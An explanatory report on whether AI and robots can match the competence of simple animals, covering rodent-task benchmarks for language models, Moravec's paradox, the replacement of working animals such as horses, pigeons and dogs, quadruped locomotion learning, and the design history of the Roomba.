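# Whether AI can match simple animals, and why companies aim at human-level work instead

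## What animal-level competence means

A machine has animal-level competence if it performs about as well as a named animal on tasks that animal does well, such as learning a maze for a rat or crossing the gap between two branches for a squirrel. This report examines whether engineers can build machines with the competence of simple animals, what such machines could do, and why commercial money might go to human-level or general-purpose systems instead. A human-level system does a stated kind of work about as well as a competent person, while a company can sell a general-purpose system for many unrelated tasks.

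AI has reached human-level work before matching simple animals, the reverse of the order one might expect. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859. He had worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

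*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which several AI models, including Claude, steered a four-legged robot around an office. Each model had to complete one lap of the hallway using vision alone, and all of them failed. Sometimes a model failed to recognize the corridor it needed as it passed. Sometimes it turned too far or not far enough, lost its bearings and set off in the wrong direction. Laboratory rats learn harder routes than this. The trial was informal, and the same team's simulated tests show newer models improving quickly, so the failure may not last. But purpose-built robots also have gaps in their abilities. For *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), Quanta Magazine asked Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes one of the leading humanoids, whether the robot could handle any set of stairs or any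 doorway. Hurst answered, "Not reliably."

This report uses three technical terms throughout. Claude is a language model, which *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) defines as a neural network trained on massive amounts of text to predict the next or missing word. Companies then train it further to follow instructions, and often give it images too. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error with numerical rewards. Engineers use it to teach robots to walk by running a simulated robot through a huge number of attempts, until the network has learned a "policy", a rule for turning sensor readings into movements. A world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene will change, including in response to the machine's own actions, so the machine can try out a plan before acting on it. Researchers disagree about whether language models already contain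 a world model. Fellous and colleagues write that they seem to, while the neurobiologist Michael Stryker, in a statement printed in the same work, flatly denies it.

### One task, or one way of life

Two modest-sounding goals are easy to confuse: a machine that does one thing, and a machine that does what a simple animal does. A narrow system does one task or a small family of tasks. A chess program is the usual example, and the best ones beat every living player. A rat has the opposite profile. Nothing it does looks impressive next to grandmaster chess, but the same rat finds food, remembers where the food was, runs from danger and raises its young, in places that nobody has prepared for it. Its competence is limited in height but not in breadth, at least within a rat's way of life. (The breadth does have edges. A rat with a stream and a pile of branches will not build a dam.)

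Being "only as good as a rat" is therefore a demanding standard. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* that programs could defeat anyone at chess, but no effective system could walk to the shelf, take down the chess set, lay out the pieces and move them through a game. Nor could any machine build a nest or forage for berries. They also stressed that narrow skill can be brittle. A program that outplays people at the video game *Breakout* may fail when someone slightly alters the rules, or even a few pixels, because it has learned which action goes with which picture and may have learned nothing about balls and walls.

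Another of their examples, the self-driving car, is less convincing now. They argued that the car has no general grasp of what a crate or a plastic bag is, so it may brake hard for a drifting bag and miss the danger of a crate sliding off a truck. That may be true, but *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in AI as Normal Technology, describes self-driving cars as already much safer than human drivers. A system can lack an animal's breadth and still do a valuable job very well, which matters for the question about money.

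### Three standards of comparison

The claim that a machine is "as capable as a rat" could rest on the machine's score at a task, its computing power, or its behaviour across a whole life.

Test scores are the easiest evidence of animal-level competence to collect. In *CheeseBench*, Bugaud (2026) turned nine classic rodent experiments into small text maps and had language models move through them. The instructions listed the possible moves and gave general advice on strategy but didn't state the goal, which the models had to discover from rewards, much as a rat does in an unfamiliar apparatus. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 86.7% of trials on average, compared with about 78.9% for rodents and 38% for random moves.

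Performance varies widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. In the radial arm maze, which has eight arms with food in four of them, the animal must collect all the food without re-entering an arm it has already visited. Opus 4.7 did this every time, compared with about 70% of the time for rodents. In the shuttle box, a signal warns of a coming shock, and the animal must cross to the other compartment in time to avoid it. Rats succeed on about 70% of trials, while most of the strongest models scored between 10% and 40%.

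The comparison with rodents is rough. Bugaud estimated the rodent figures from published learning curves and calls them order-of-magnitude reference points. The real animals had several training sessions, which the models did not, and this put the models at a disadvantage. But the text format made the task easier in other ways. In the Morris water maze, a rodent has to swim until it finds a platform hidden under the surface, while the text version shows the platform as a symbol on the map. The text map also removes nearly all the physical parts of a rat's task, including smell, balance and the need to recognise a wall.

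Computing power gives a second standard. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, does the sum for the human brain. It has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and each firing does roughly the work of one arithmetic operation. Multiplying these gives

$$10^{14} \times (1 \text{ to } 100) = 10^{14} \text{ to } 10^{16} \text{ FLOP/s},$$

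where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers and FLOP/s is the number done per second. A single H100, a chip common in AI data centres, falls in about the same range. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, built a forecast of robots from lizard to human level on estimates of this kind. Since a rat's brain is hundreds of times smaller than a person's, one such chip ought to match a whole colony of rats. No chip forages, of course. Erdil's own conclusion is that the brain must run better algorithms for some tasks, because current AI systems already use at least as much computation as a brain and far more data.

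The most demanding standard is to match an animal's behaviour across its life. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in a typed conversation, and one of his sample requests was for a sonnet. Chatbots now write sonnets on demand, and Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026) asks whether that makes them intelligent. Another problem with Turing's test is that an intelligent animal such as an elephant would fail it. Zador and colleagues propose an "embodied Turing test" instead. An artificial animal, either a robot or a simulated body in a simulated world, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the living animal. The test would vary by species, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Biologists have recorded much of the behaviour of some laboratory species,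 and researchers could score artificial animals against those records. In 2022 the group judged that no AI system was close to passing.

Taken literally, this test requires more than a machine needs to be useful. A machine that built better dams than a beaver would fail if it used a method no beaver uses. For most practical purposes, it is enough for a machine to do the range of things the animal does, about as well, in the conditions the animal copes with.

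The same system can do well by one of the three standards and badly by another. Claude Opus 4.7 never failed the text version of the radial arm maze, but it scored 3% on one of the simulated robot tests run by Berman and colleagues. In that test, it had to get a four-legged robot to a visible goal while invisible walls blocked the direct route. Computing power doesn't reliably predict scores either. Bugaud also tested a very simple reinforcement-learning program, which keeps a table of situations and the value of each move. It needs almost no computation compared with a language model, yet it scored 100% in the shuttle box, where the big models did very badly, and zero in the mazes.

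Researchers compared running animals with running robots on five subsystems involved in running. Popular Science's *Why animals run faster than their robot doppelgängers… for now* reports that the engineered parts beat the biological ones with only minor exceptions, but the animals still moved better overall. The researchers attributed this to how well animals control all the parts together.

Even within a single task, whether AI matches an animal can depend on the version of the task. Popular Science's *Rats beat AI at recognizing obscured objects* describes how Italian researchers trained rats to pick out objects on a screen and then gave an image-recognition network the same problem. When the object was in its normal position, the network's first layer was enough to match the rats. When the researchers rotated or resized the object, the network needed more layers and more computation to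 match them. It also had more trouble than the rats with partly hidden objects.

### Moravec's paradox

Computers could prove theorems before they could navigate corridors, an odd order of events known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

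Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has been refining animals' ability to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People find seeing easy and abstract thought hard because they are far better at seeing.

Erdil thinks this is partly right but adds a condition. Age alone cannot make a skill hard for computers, because basic communication is also ancient and computers exchange information far faster than people do. The skill must also have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. Erdil also argues that evolution cannot have stored the brain's knowledge directly in the genome, which holds about 400 megabytes. Recording the strength of every synapse would take about 100 terabytes, some 250,000 times as much. Evolution must instead have supplied a design and a way of learning, which engineers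 would have to match. Erdil concedes a gap in the argument, since more time for selection helps only if there was a better design to find.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence offers a different explanation, which does not rely on evolutionary history. People cannot introspect on how they hold a pencil or wipe with a sponge, so nobody can write those skills down as a program. This accounts well for the failures of hand-written robot software, but less well for those of systems that learn from examples or by trial and error, since they do not need anyone to explain the skill.

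Narayanan's essay in AI as Normal Technology argues that the paradox establishes very little because nobody has ever tested it. A test would rate a broad sample of tasks for difficulty to people and to machines, then check whether the pattern holds. Researchers instead consider the tasks they find interesting. They leave out the many tasks that are easy for both, like playing tic-tac-toe, and those that are hard for both, like predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks will seem to support the paradox whether or not it is true. Narayanan also points to object recognition, once a favourite example of a skill that machines could not acquire. Around 2012, neural networks running on graphics chips improved at it dramatically, and people stopped using it as an example.

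This objection is strong against treating the paradox as a law, but weaker against Moravec's original observation. Computers did play good checkers before any robot moved like a toddler, no matter who picked the examples. Erdil's version has done reasonably well as a forecast. In December 2024, Erdil predicted that AI would automate the abstract parts of mathematics early, and the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons later. That now looks right, at least for mathematics.

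The paradox doesn't show that animal skills are out of reach for machines or that reasoning in general is easy for them, and it can't be used to predict how long animal skills will take. In an essay published ten months before the Riemann proof, Narayanan calls superhuman AI reasoning a myth, which is hard to reconcile with that proof. But Narayanan also distinguishes closed domains, where a machine can immediately check whether an answer is right, from open ones such as law, where it can't. A proof that a computer can check line by line belongs to a closed domain.

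### Whether abilities form a ladder

The terms "animal level" and "human level" suggest a single scale of competence, with insects near the bottom, rats and cats in the middle, and people at the top. If so, working up from simple animals is a sensible route to human-level machines, and a company that skips the lower levels will have to return to them later.

Zador and colleagues argue that almost all animals move towards some things and away from others. Further skills build on this, such as combining sight with smell, returning to a remembered place, or weighing a reward against a threat, and even worms have some of these in simple form. They therefore propose a series of embodied Turing tests that runs from worms through flies, fish and rodents to primates, with each test building on the last. They expect that once a system reproduces one species faithfully, adapting it to another may be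 straightforward, and that the last step, from animal to human, will be much smaller than the steps before it. (Yann LeCun, one of the co-authors, uses the house cat as his own standard.) Fellous and colleagues also see a clear continuity between the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees and that of people.

The octopus is an awkward example, though. Its ancestors split from ours more than 500 million years ago, before either line had much of a brain, so it isn't a lower stage on the way to humans. Evolution branches, and each branch gets good at what its own way of life requires, so animals such as beavers and squirrels can't be ranked as higher or lower than each other.

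Machines are even harder than animals to rank on a single scale of ability. An airliner flies faster and farther than any bird and carries more, but it cannot land on a branch. Zador and colleagues use that comparison to argue that anyone who wants to land on a branch should study birds. That is fair, but the comparison also shows that a machine can far outperform an animal in some ways while lacking most of its abilities. Language models are just as uneven. Erdil notes that many can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them, which no person can do. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, in which case models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggle to plan a wedding.

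The ladder may still be a reasonable order in which to build robots, even though it is a poor way to rank existing AI systems. Language models learned from text written by people who already had eyes, hands and a sense of where they were. The models may therefore have gained the results of animal competence without the competence itself. A robot that has to act in a kitchen or a forest may not be able to get as much from text.

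## Working animals and the machines that replaced them

People have paid for animal-level competence for thousands of years by keeping working animals. A mule gives a farmer muscle and an explosives dog gives an airport a nose, each with enough perception to use it. If there is money in copying what animals can do, some of it ought to be in replacing these animals. But the machines that have displaced working animals so far copied very little of the animal.

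### Horses and engines

American farms had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a study for the US Department of Agriculture. The decline accelerated, from 44% over the two decades to 1940 to 46% in the 1940s and 57% in the next eight years. The number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954, according to the farm news service Southeast AgNet (2026).

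Tractors were faster and cheaper to run. Csorba cites a 1943 study in the South in which using a tractor instead of mules cut operating expenses per acre by up to half for certain jobs. The animals remained in use longest on small cotton and tobacco farms, where labour was cheap and the owner could not afford a tractor without also doing paid work for neighbours. About two-thirds of the farms that still used horses or mules in 1956 worked them for fewer than ten days that year.

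A horse has a fair amount of judgement, which a tractor lacks. *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams and colleagues, 2003) is a NASA report that proposes the horse as a model for automated vehicles. It gives the example of a cyclist hurrying across a crowded park who has to keep stopping to read a map. A horse rider could read the map on the move, because the horse avoids trees and people without instruction. If the horse is unsure where to go, it slows down, and the rider feels the change. The rider can let the horse choose its path on a loose rein, or shorten the rein to take direct control.

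Early motorists gave up the horse's intelligence. Pessimists Archive's *Horses Were Self Driving* quotes an observer who warned in 1896 that the driver of a horseless carriage lacked "the advantage of the intelligence of the horse in shaping his path". He was right, but people bought the machines anyway. Nearly every cart and plough already had a person with it who could take over the steering, so the engine only had to be better at pulling. In 2003, Flemisch and colleagues still thought it premature to expect to build anything as intelligent as a horse. Tractors had replaced horses half a century earlier, while self-driving cars were still prototypes.

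### Pigeons in a missile

With horses, buyers mostly wanted the muscle. In Project Pigeon, a weapons project of the Second World War, the American military considered paying for an animal's eyes. The Pelican was a gliding missile with steerable wings, and no homing device had yet managed to steer it. The psychologist B. F. Skinner, in *Pigeons in a Pelican* (1960), describes how his team proposed to do it with birds:

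1. A lens in the missile's nose threw an image of the ground ahead onto a translucent plate, within reach of a harnessed pigeon.
2. The pigeon, which had learned to peck at the target for grain, pecked wherever the target's image appeared on the plate.
3. Each peck jolted open four air valves at the plate's edges. If the image was in the centre, all four let in the same amount of air. If it had drifted by even a quarter of an inch, more air came in on one side.
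4. The uneven air pressure moved a diaphragm, which sent a correction to the missile's steering. As the missile turned, the image would move back towards the centre.

The bird had to be persistent, though it didn't need to understand flight. To teach this persistence, the trainers released grain only after varying numbers of pecks, until a pigeon would track a target for minutes without food. They also taught the birds to ignore patches that stood for clouds or anti-aircraft fire, and to stay on one target while another was in view. The final design had three pigeons, each with its own lens and plate, so that two could outvote a bird that paused or strayed.

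The pigeons did well in laboratory tests but never guided a weapon in combat. One pigeon kept a simulated missile aimed at a street intersection in an aerial photograph for five minutes, even though pausing for a second or two would have lost the target. By December 1943, three pigeons together were steering a simulator, which tilted and turned like the Pelican, toward a target that moved around a room.

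The government's Office of Scientific Research and Development had given the food company General Mills $25,000 to develop the device, according to MIT Technology Review. In January 1944 the office refused to extend the contract, then allowed one more hearing. A specialist in control systems told the committee that the missile would swing wildly and lose its target. He calculated that the pigeons could not have produced the signals Skinner reported. Skinner thought the mismatch arose because pecks near the edge of the plate were glancing, so the air they let in wasn't proportional to the error. Another scientist confirmed that the simulator had worked. The committee then watched a live pigeon in a box peck perfectly at its target, and several of the scientists struggled not to laugh. The official letter said that more work on pigeons would delay projects with "more immediate promise of combat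 application".

Skinner blamed the physicists for not believing that anyone could reliably control a pigeon's behaviour. He was not a neutral witness, but later tests partly support him. The Navy revived the idea in 1948 as ORCON, for "organic control", and tested pigeons on film of a ship as seen from a plane approaching at 600 miles per hour. A single bird occasionally lost the target but otherwise tracked it surprisingly well. According to the U.S. Army, the Navy cancelled the work in 1953, once electronic guidance had proved reliable.

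In 1960 Skinner wrote that only far larger and heavier electronics would equal a pigeon's performance. That may well have been true of the pigeon's ability to recognise patterns. But guiding a missile only requires the direction of the target, which a device can find by following radar reflections or noise, without recognising a ship.

### Dogs and electronic noses

Machines have not replaced the dogs that detect explosives. The TSA, the US airport security agency, trains these dogs and pairs them with its own inspectors or with local police, whose costs it partly reimburses. For 2013 it requested about $96 million to fund 921 teams, according to the travel news site Skift. That is about $104,000 per team per year, and the full cost is higher because the police forces pay part of it themselves. The figure also covers much more than the dog, including some of the cost of its handler.

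Whether the dogs are worth this money is disputed. In 2013 the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, told the TSA to assess whether its passenger-screening dogs were effective, and hidden-camera videos showed teams missing decoys. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general later concluded that the TSA could have better spent the nearly $77 million that went to these teams in fiscal 2018, according to HSToday's *OIG Suggests Passenger Screening Canine Teams Are a Waste of Money*.

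Tests of the dogs' noses have given better results. *Exploring ideal scent detection dog characteristics for successful professional deployment* cites trials in which police dogs searched for hidden drugs. The dogs took about a minute and correctly found the drugs in 87.7% of the trials. In 5.3% the dog pointed to the wrong place, and in the rest it found nothing within ten minutes.

The machine alternative to a detection dog is the electronic nose, a set of gas sensors with software that learns which pattern of responses goes with which smell. Researchers score both dogs and devices on sensitivity, the share of real cases they catch, and specificity, the share of clean samples they correctly pass. Across 52 studies of cancer diagnosis, electronic noses ranged from 48.3% to 95.8% on sensitivity and from 10% to 100% on specificity. The best devices are about as good as a good dog, but one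 with 10% specificity raises a false alarm for nine out of ten healthy people.

Dogs' performance also varies. *eNose technologies in the detection of cancer* describes two German Shepherds in Milan that reached 99.3% sensitivity and 98.2% specificity on urine samples from prostate cancer patients and healthy people, but also six dogs that picked out bladder cancer only 41% of the time, compared with 14% expected by chance. In *At what cycle threshold level are dogs able to detect SARS-CoV-2*, 11 dogs sniffed sweat samples for COVID-19. The best dog detected 87% of infections, while the results of five others were too weak to rule out chance. Buyers of dogs, like buyers of electronic noses, therefore can't predict much about the next one from a single good result.

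*The Role of Olfaction in Dogs*, a review, finds that dogs often equal or exceed the sensitivity of laboratory instruments, especially in field conditions. This may be partly because a dog also does the searching. It walks through a warehouse, notices a faint trace and follows it to the right box, whereas researchers in the cancer studies gave the device its sample. An engine could take over a horse's pulling and leave the steering to the driver. A dog's sniffing is harder to separate from its searching, because a handler can't smell where to go next.

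### Robot guide dogs

A guide dog's work is even harder to divide up, because the person it leads cannot see what it misses. Guide dogs are scarce because they are expensive and take a long time to train, and *Not an Obstacle for Dog, but a Hazard for Human* (2026) presents four-legged robots as an alternative that could be mass-produced. It also notes that most earlier studies of what blind users want from these robots relied on a hidden human operator.

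For *GuideNav*, Hwang, Giudice and colleagues (2025) first interviewed 26 guide-dog handlers and nine trainers, then fitted a camera and a rigid harness handle to a Go2, a robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree. A sighted person drives the robot along a route once by remote control while it stores a sequence of pictures. Later, the robot compares its camera view with those pictures, works out which one comes next, and walks towards the place where that picture was taken. Each kilometre of route takes up about 24 megabytes.

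Three blind or low-vision handlers and one blindfolded trainer walked a total of 4.9 km with the robot. It made all 46 turns correctly, with one collision and six interventions by the researchers. One handler called it "pretty easy". The trainer rated its usability at 52.5 out of 100, compared with 80 for a guide dog. The trainer said that a handler can feel a dog slow down through the harness as it nears a curve, and that the robot gives fewer such cues.

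The robot is also slow. Its distances and times give an average speed of about 0.66 metres per second, less than half the 1.4 that the same team lists as a requirement. More seriously, GuideNav has no component for planning a way around new obstacles, so a person has to step in if, for example, a van is parked across the pavement. Even a robot that avoids obstacles may do so only for itself. *Not an Obstacle for Dog* points out that most research still concentrates on the robot's own path, and a branch that passes well above a robot can hit its user in the face. Trainers told Hwang and colleagues that a safe path needs 1.8 metres of clear height.

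Some of the remaining difficulty lies with the user. *CANINE* (2026) describes a system that coaches people to walk with a robot guide. People who were coached navigated better than those given only general instruction, and they kept the skill for at least two weeks.

### How a robot learns to run

These guide-dog teams all bought robots that could already walk. Ten years ago, getting a robot to walk would have been a research project of its own. The change came largely from reinforcement learning in simulation. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) explains that training a real robot this way would be too slow and might break it.

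Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report the fastest result so far in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*. They ran 4,096 copies of a simulated robot at once on a single graphics card. Each copy received a target speed, earned reward for matching it, and lost reward for tilting, jerky movement and wasted power. The target speeds went up to 6 metres per second at first, and later up to 12. Because a robot can't go from standing still to sprinting instantly, the team kept each new target within 1 metre per second of the robot's current speed.

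The next problem is the "sim-to-real gap" between the simulated world and the real one, which *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) attributes to real-world factors that the simulation leaves out. One common remedy is to vary the simulated robot's physical properties and add errors to its sensor readings, so that the policy can't depend on exact values. Tao and colleagues did this and also modelled the motors much more carefully. A motor produces less turning force when it spins fast, because the spinning uses up part of the available voltage. If the simulator leaves this out, the policy learns to run with turning force that the real motors can't produce. In a like-for-like comparison, the full method reached 12.4 metres per second, against 11.0 without modelling this limit.

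The team then loaded the policy onto a real 36.5 kg robot, where it issued commands 50 times a second. The robot ran at 13.2 metres per second on a treadmill and 11.65 (about 42 km/h) outdoors, which the team believes is a record for a four-legged robot. Earlier robots that learned to walk typically crossed mixed terrain at under 1 metre per second, so running is one animal skill that machines are acquiring quickly, though a racing greyhound is still much faster.

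Laboratories are among the main customers for the robots. The GuideNav and *CANINE* teams both used the Unitree Go2, and researchers like the smaller Unitree models because they are cheap. Boston Dynamics' Spot is aimed at industry. Both companies' robots walk well, but customers have to supply most of the other behavior a dog would provide.

### What the work is worth

Current spending on working animals probably understates what a good machine could earn. Guide dogs are scarce, and trainers in the GuideNav study suggested that a robot might suit people who can't or don't want to care for a dog, or who are waiting for their next one. Budgets still give a sense of scale, and airport security is a convenient example because dogs and people work there side by side.

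A House spending bill for fiscal 2027 would provide $34.1 million to reimburse agencies for dog teams and $6.1 billion for the TSA's frontline screeners, according to AAAE's *Key Airport Priorities Included in House DHS Subcommittee FY27 Funding Recommendations*, from the association of American airport executives. In millions of dollars,

$$\frac{6{,}100}{34.1} \approx 179.$$

That ratio is too high, because the reimbursements are only part of what the dogs cost. But if the whole dog programme now costs twice what the TSA requested for 2013, or about $192 million, the screeners would still cost about 32 times as much. A machine that did the work of one screener in 30 would then save roughly as much as one that replaced every dog team the TSA pays for, handlers included.

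## Insect-like robots and the Roomba

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, started with insects because they are easier for a machine to imitate than horses or dogs. In 1990 he founded iRobot with his students Colin Angle and Helen Greiner. The company sold tens of millions of robots, most famously the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner controlled by little more than a few reflexes.

MIT Technology Review's *Rodney Brooks* (2019) traces Brooks's idea to December 1984, when he spent a month at his in-laws' home in Thailand. He spoke no Thai, so he had long hours to watch the insects. Some had only about 100,000 neurons, yet they hunted, foraged, mated and dodged when he tried to slap them. Brooks decided that their brains must work without the kind of mathematics he required of his robots.

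Robots at the time were very slow. Shakey, built in the late 1960s, needed a wireless link to a mainframe computer to find its way around rooms of large blocks. In the late 1970s, Moravec's cart would roll for a while, stop, take pictures and plot its next move. It could avoid obstacles, but it moved only one metre every 15 minutes.

### The world as its own model

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) blamed the slow progress of AI on most researchers' assumption that perception turns a scene into a list of named things and their relations, which a central program then reasons about. In a classic exercise about a monkey and some bananas, the list records the boxes, the bananas and what is above what. Brooks pointed out that this list doesn't help a program decide whether the bananas are rotten. The right description depends on the task, so no vision system can supply one that suits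 every task. Programs of this kind also can't assume anything that nobody has explicitly stated, and attempts to fix this made them ever more cumbersome.

He proposed instead building complete robotic creatures, however simple, that sense and act in the real world, and then adding abilities one at a time. Such a robot does not need a stored description of its surroundings because "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so the robot only has to sense the right parts of it often enough.

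Like Moravec, Brooks pointed out that perception and movement took a long time to evolve. He inferred that language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can move around and survive in a changing world. He considered the objection that symbols were perhaps the great invention, since progress sped up once they evolved, and that AI researchers should start there. He answered that mobile robots relying on symbols performed worse than his. That was a fair reply about mobile robots in 1990, but it gave little evidence about reasoning without a body.

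### Reflexes in layers

This led to behaviour-based control, in which simple rules connect sensing to action. Some rules take priority over others, and there is no central model of the world. Allen, the first robot Brooks built this way, looked like an upside-down dustbin on wheels. It sensed objects by sonar, and its control program had three layers.

The lowest layer kept Allen from hitting things. Each sonar echo counted as a push away from whatever had reflected it, and the push weakened with the square of the distance. In symbols, the total push was proportional to

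$$\mathbf{F} = -\sum_i \frac{\mathbf{u}_i}{d_i^{2}},$$

where $d_i$ is the distance to object $i$ and $\mathbf{u}_i$ is an arrow of length one pointing towards it. An object one metre away therefore pushed four times as hard as an object two metres away. If the total was strong enough, Allen moved in that direction. A separate reflex halted the robot when something was right in front of it. With this layer alone, Allen sat in the middle of a room until someone approached, then scurried off.

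A wandering layer chose a random direction about every ten seconds and added it to the push from the obstacles. Above it, an exploring layer used the sonar to find distant places and steered the robot toward them, suppressing the wandering. The exploring layer tracked where the robot actually went, so it could correct the heading after a detour around an obstacle without a message from the avoidance layer.

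Allen's program contained no plan, though anyone watching might have thought the robot had planned its route. The lack of a plan bothered some of the older AI researchers. When Brooks presented Allen at a conference, one of them whispered to another, "Why is this young man throwing his career away?"

A later robot called Herbert wandered around offices and collected empty soda cans from people's desks. The arm's own rules monitored the wheels and started the arm moving once they had stopped, without any signal from the part of the program that found a can and lined the robot up with it. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and the arm would retract exactly as if the robot had found the can itself.

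This kind of control needs very little computing. Brooks's group fitted the whole three-layer program for Tom and Jerry, a pair of robotic toy cars, onto a chip with 256 logic gates. Brooks thought robots could become cheap enough for jobs that nobody had considered worth a robot. For example, he imagined a colony of tiny robots that would stay on a television screen and keep it clean.

### Inside the first Roomba

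The cleaning robot that reached people's homes was larger. In 1999 two iRobot engineers, Joe Jones and Paul Sandin, proposed a cheap floor cleaner called DustPuppy, and management gave them $10,000 and two weeks to build a prototype. A naming firm later renamed it the Roomba. In *Don't Fear the Robot*, Jones (2020) explains how the Roomba worked.

The robot had to visit every part of the floor without getting stuck, and Jones says this takes at least two behaviours, here called Cruise and Escape. Cruise uses no sensors and constantly signals the motors to drive forward. Escape responds to two switches on the front bumper. If the left switch closes, Escape signals the motors to spin the robot to the right, and if the right switch closes, to the left. If both close at once, the direction is arbitrary. If neither closes, Escape sends no signal. When both behaviours send a command, a bit of code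 called the arbiter lets through the one from Escape, which has higher priority.

Suppose the left side of the bumper hits a chair leg:

| Moment | Left switch | Cruise sends | Escape sends | Motors do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing open floor | open | forward | nothing | forward |
| Bumper hits the chair leg | closed | forward | spin right | spin right |
| Robot turns, still touching | closed | forward | spin right | spin right |
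| Bumper comes free | open | forward | nothing | forward |

If the robot still hits the chair leg on its new heading, the switch closes again and the robot turns a little further. It can always turn on the spot because its body is round and the drive wheels sit on the diameter. The Roomba that went on sale had some extra behaviours for efficiency, but Jones says the principle was the same.

The Roomba's path looks complicated mainly because the layout of the furniture is complicated. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, had said much the same about the winding path of an ant. People who watched the Roomba still told Jones that it must be making intricate plans.

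A person vacuums in rows, and people advised the team to program the robot to remember where it had been. But a robot can't remember its position if it has no way to sense it. Around 2000, position sensing would have added more than $1,000 to the Roomba's cost, so the robot moved at random and took longer instead. A rough calculation shows how much longer. If each stretch of travel falls on a random part of the floor, then once the robot has swept a total area $c$ times that of the floor, the fraction it has missed is about

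$$e^{-c}.$$

Perfect rows would cover the whole floor at $c = 1$, when the random path has still missed about 37% of it. By $c = 3$, the random path has missed about 5%. Few people would vacuum the living room three times over, but the extra time matters little when a robot does the work.

Power was a harder problem. An ordinary vacuum cleaner draws about 1,400 watts, which would have drained a Roomba-sized battery in about a minute. A larger battery would have cost more and made the robot too big to fit under furniture. Jones and Sandin instead borrowed from the carpet sweeper, which Melville Bissell had patented in 1876. It picks up dirt with a rotating brush and uses so little energy that a person can push it easily. The sweeper cleans more slowly and less deeply than a vacuum, but a robot that runs every day can pick up dirt before it works its way into the carpet.

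Then a focus group that had liked the prototype learned that it contained no vacuum, and halved the price they were willing to pay. The project manager said the Roomba must have one "even if it does nothing". The team could spare three watts. Jones made the air inlet so narrow that the air moved as fast as in a normal vacuum, but in tiny amounts, and this helped a little with the cleaning. At a given air speed, the power required rises with the volume of air, so three watts can move about 1/470 as much air as a normal vacuum's 1,400 watts, if the motors are equally efficient. The battery that a normal vacuum would have drained in a minute could run this one for nearly eight hours, if it powered nothing else.

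About two weeks before the company had to commit to its moulds, the latest prototype drove over some test dirt without picking it up. Jones spread crushed Cheerios on a glass table and watched the brush from below. The brush was flinging particles in all directions, and some bounced back onto the floor. A better control program would not have helped, but extending the cover behind the brush gave the brush a second chance to catch them.

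The Roomba used a control method inspired by insects, but it was much less competent than an insect. It could keep moving and get away from obstacles, as a beetle can, and that was enough for cleaning a floor. It couldn't find food, recognise anything or learn.

### Does intelligence hurt sales?

The Roomba went on sale in September 2002. Customers bought more than two million in its first two years, according to iRobot's finance chief, Wong (2025), in *Declaration of Karian Wong in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions*. Most of the robot companies that followed did much worse. Jones lists eleven that had closed by 2020, including Rethink Robotics, which Brooks had co-founded to make factory robots.

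Jones blames such failures on the neglect of three principles. A robot should do a specific job that people want done. When designers tell Jones that their robot does "everything", he takes that to mean it does nothing. The robot should also rely on technology that already works, because a product that depends on unfinished research may never arrive. Finally, it has to be cost-competitive with existing ways of doing the job, because people care about having a clean floor and won't pay extra to have a robot clean it.

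He then claims that "anything superfluous, even intelligence, works against marketplace success." He includes spare computing power in this, along with faces and cute behaviour, which lose their appeal once the owner has seen all the tricks.

Later robot vacuums seem to contradict him, since many of them have maps and cameras. Angle, then iRobot's chief executive, told VentureBeat (2020) that he used to think the perfect robot was one you never had to touch. But customers wanted to tell it when, where and how to clean. A robot that bounces around at random can't clean only the kitchen when told to. It needs a map, and customers soon became particular about the map too. Angle's successor, Gary Cohen, told Tuohy (*iRobot’s bankruptcy isn’t the end*, 2025) that people want to map their homes "in 20 minutes, not two hours".

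iRobot's vacuums built their maps from camera images, while many rivals used lidar, which measures distances by bouncing laser light off walls and furniture. Getting a map out of ordinary images takes more elaborate software. Cohen said the company had 200 software engineers developing machine learning for camera navigation and still couldn't turn it into products that worked well enough. He called this the company's biggest product mistake and switched to lidar, though Angle still thinks the switch was wrong. If Cohen is right, iRobot broke Jones's rule about relying on technology that already works. It bet on a more intelligent machine when a better sensor would have done.

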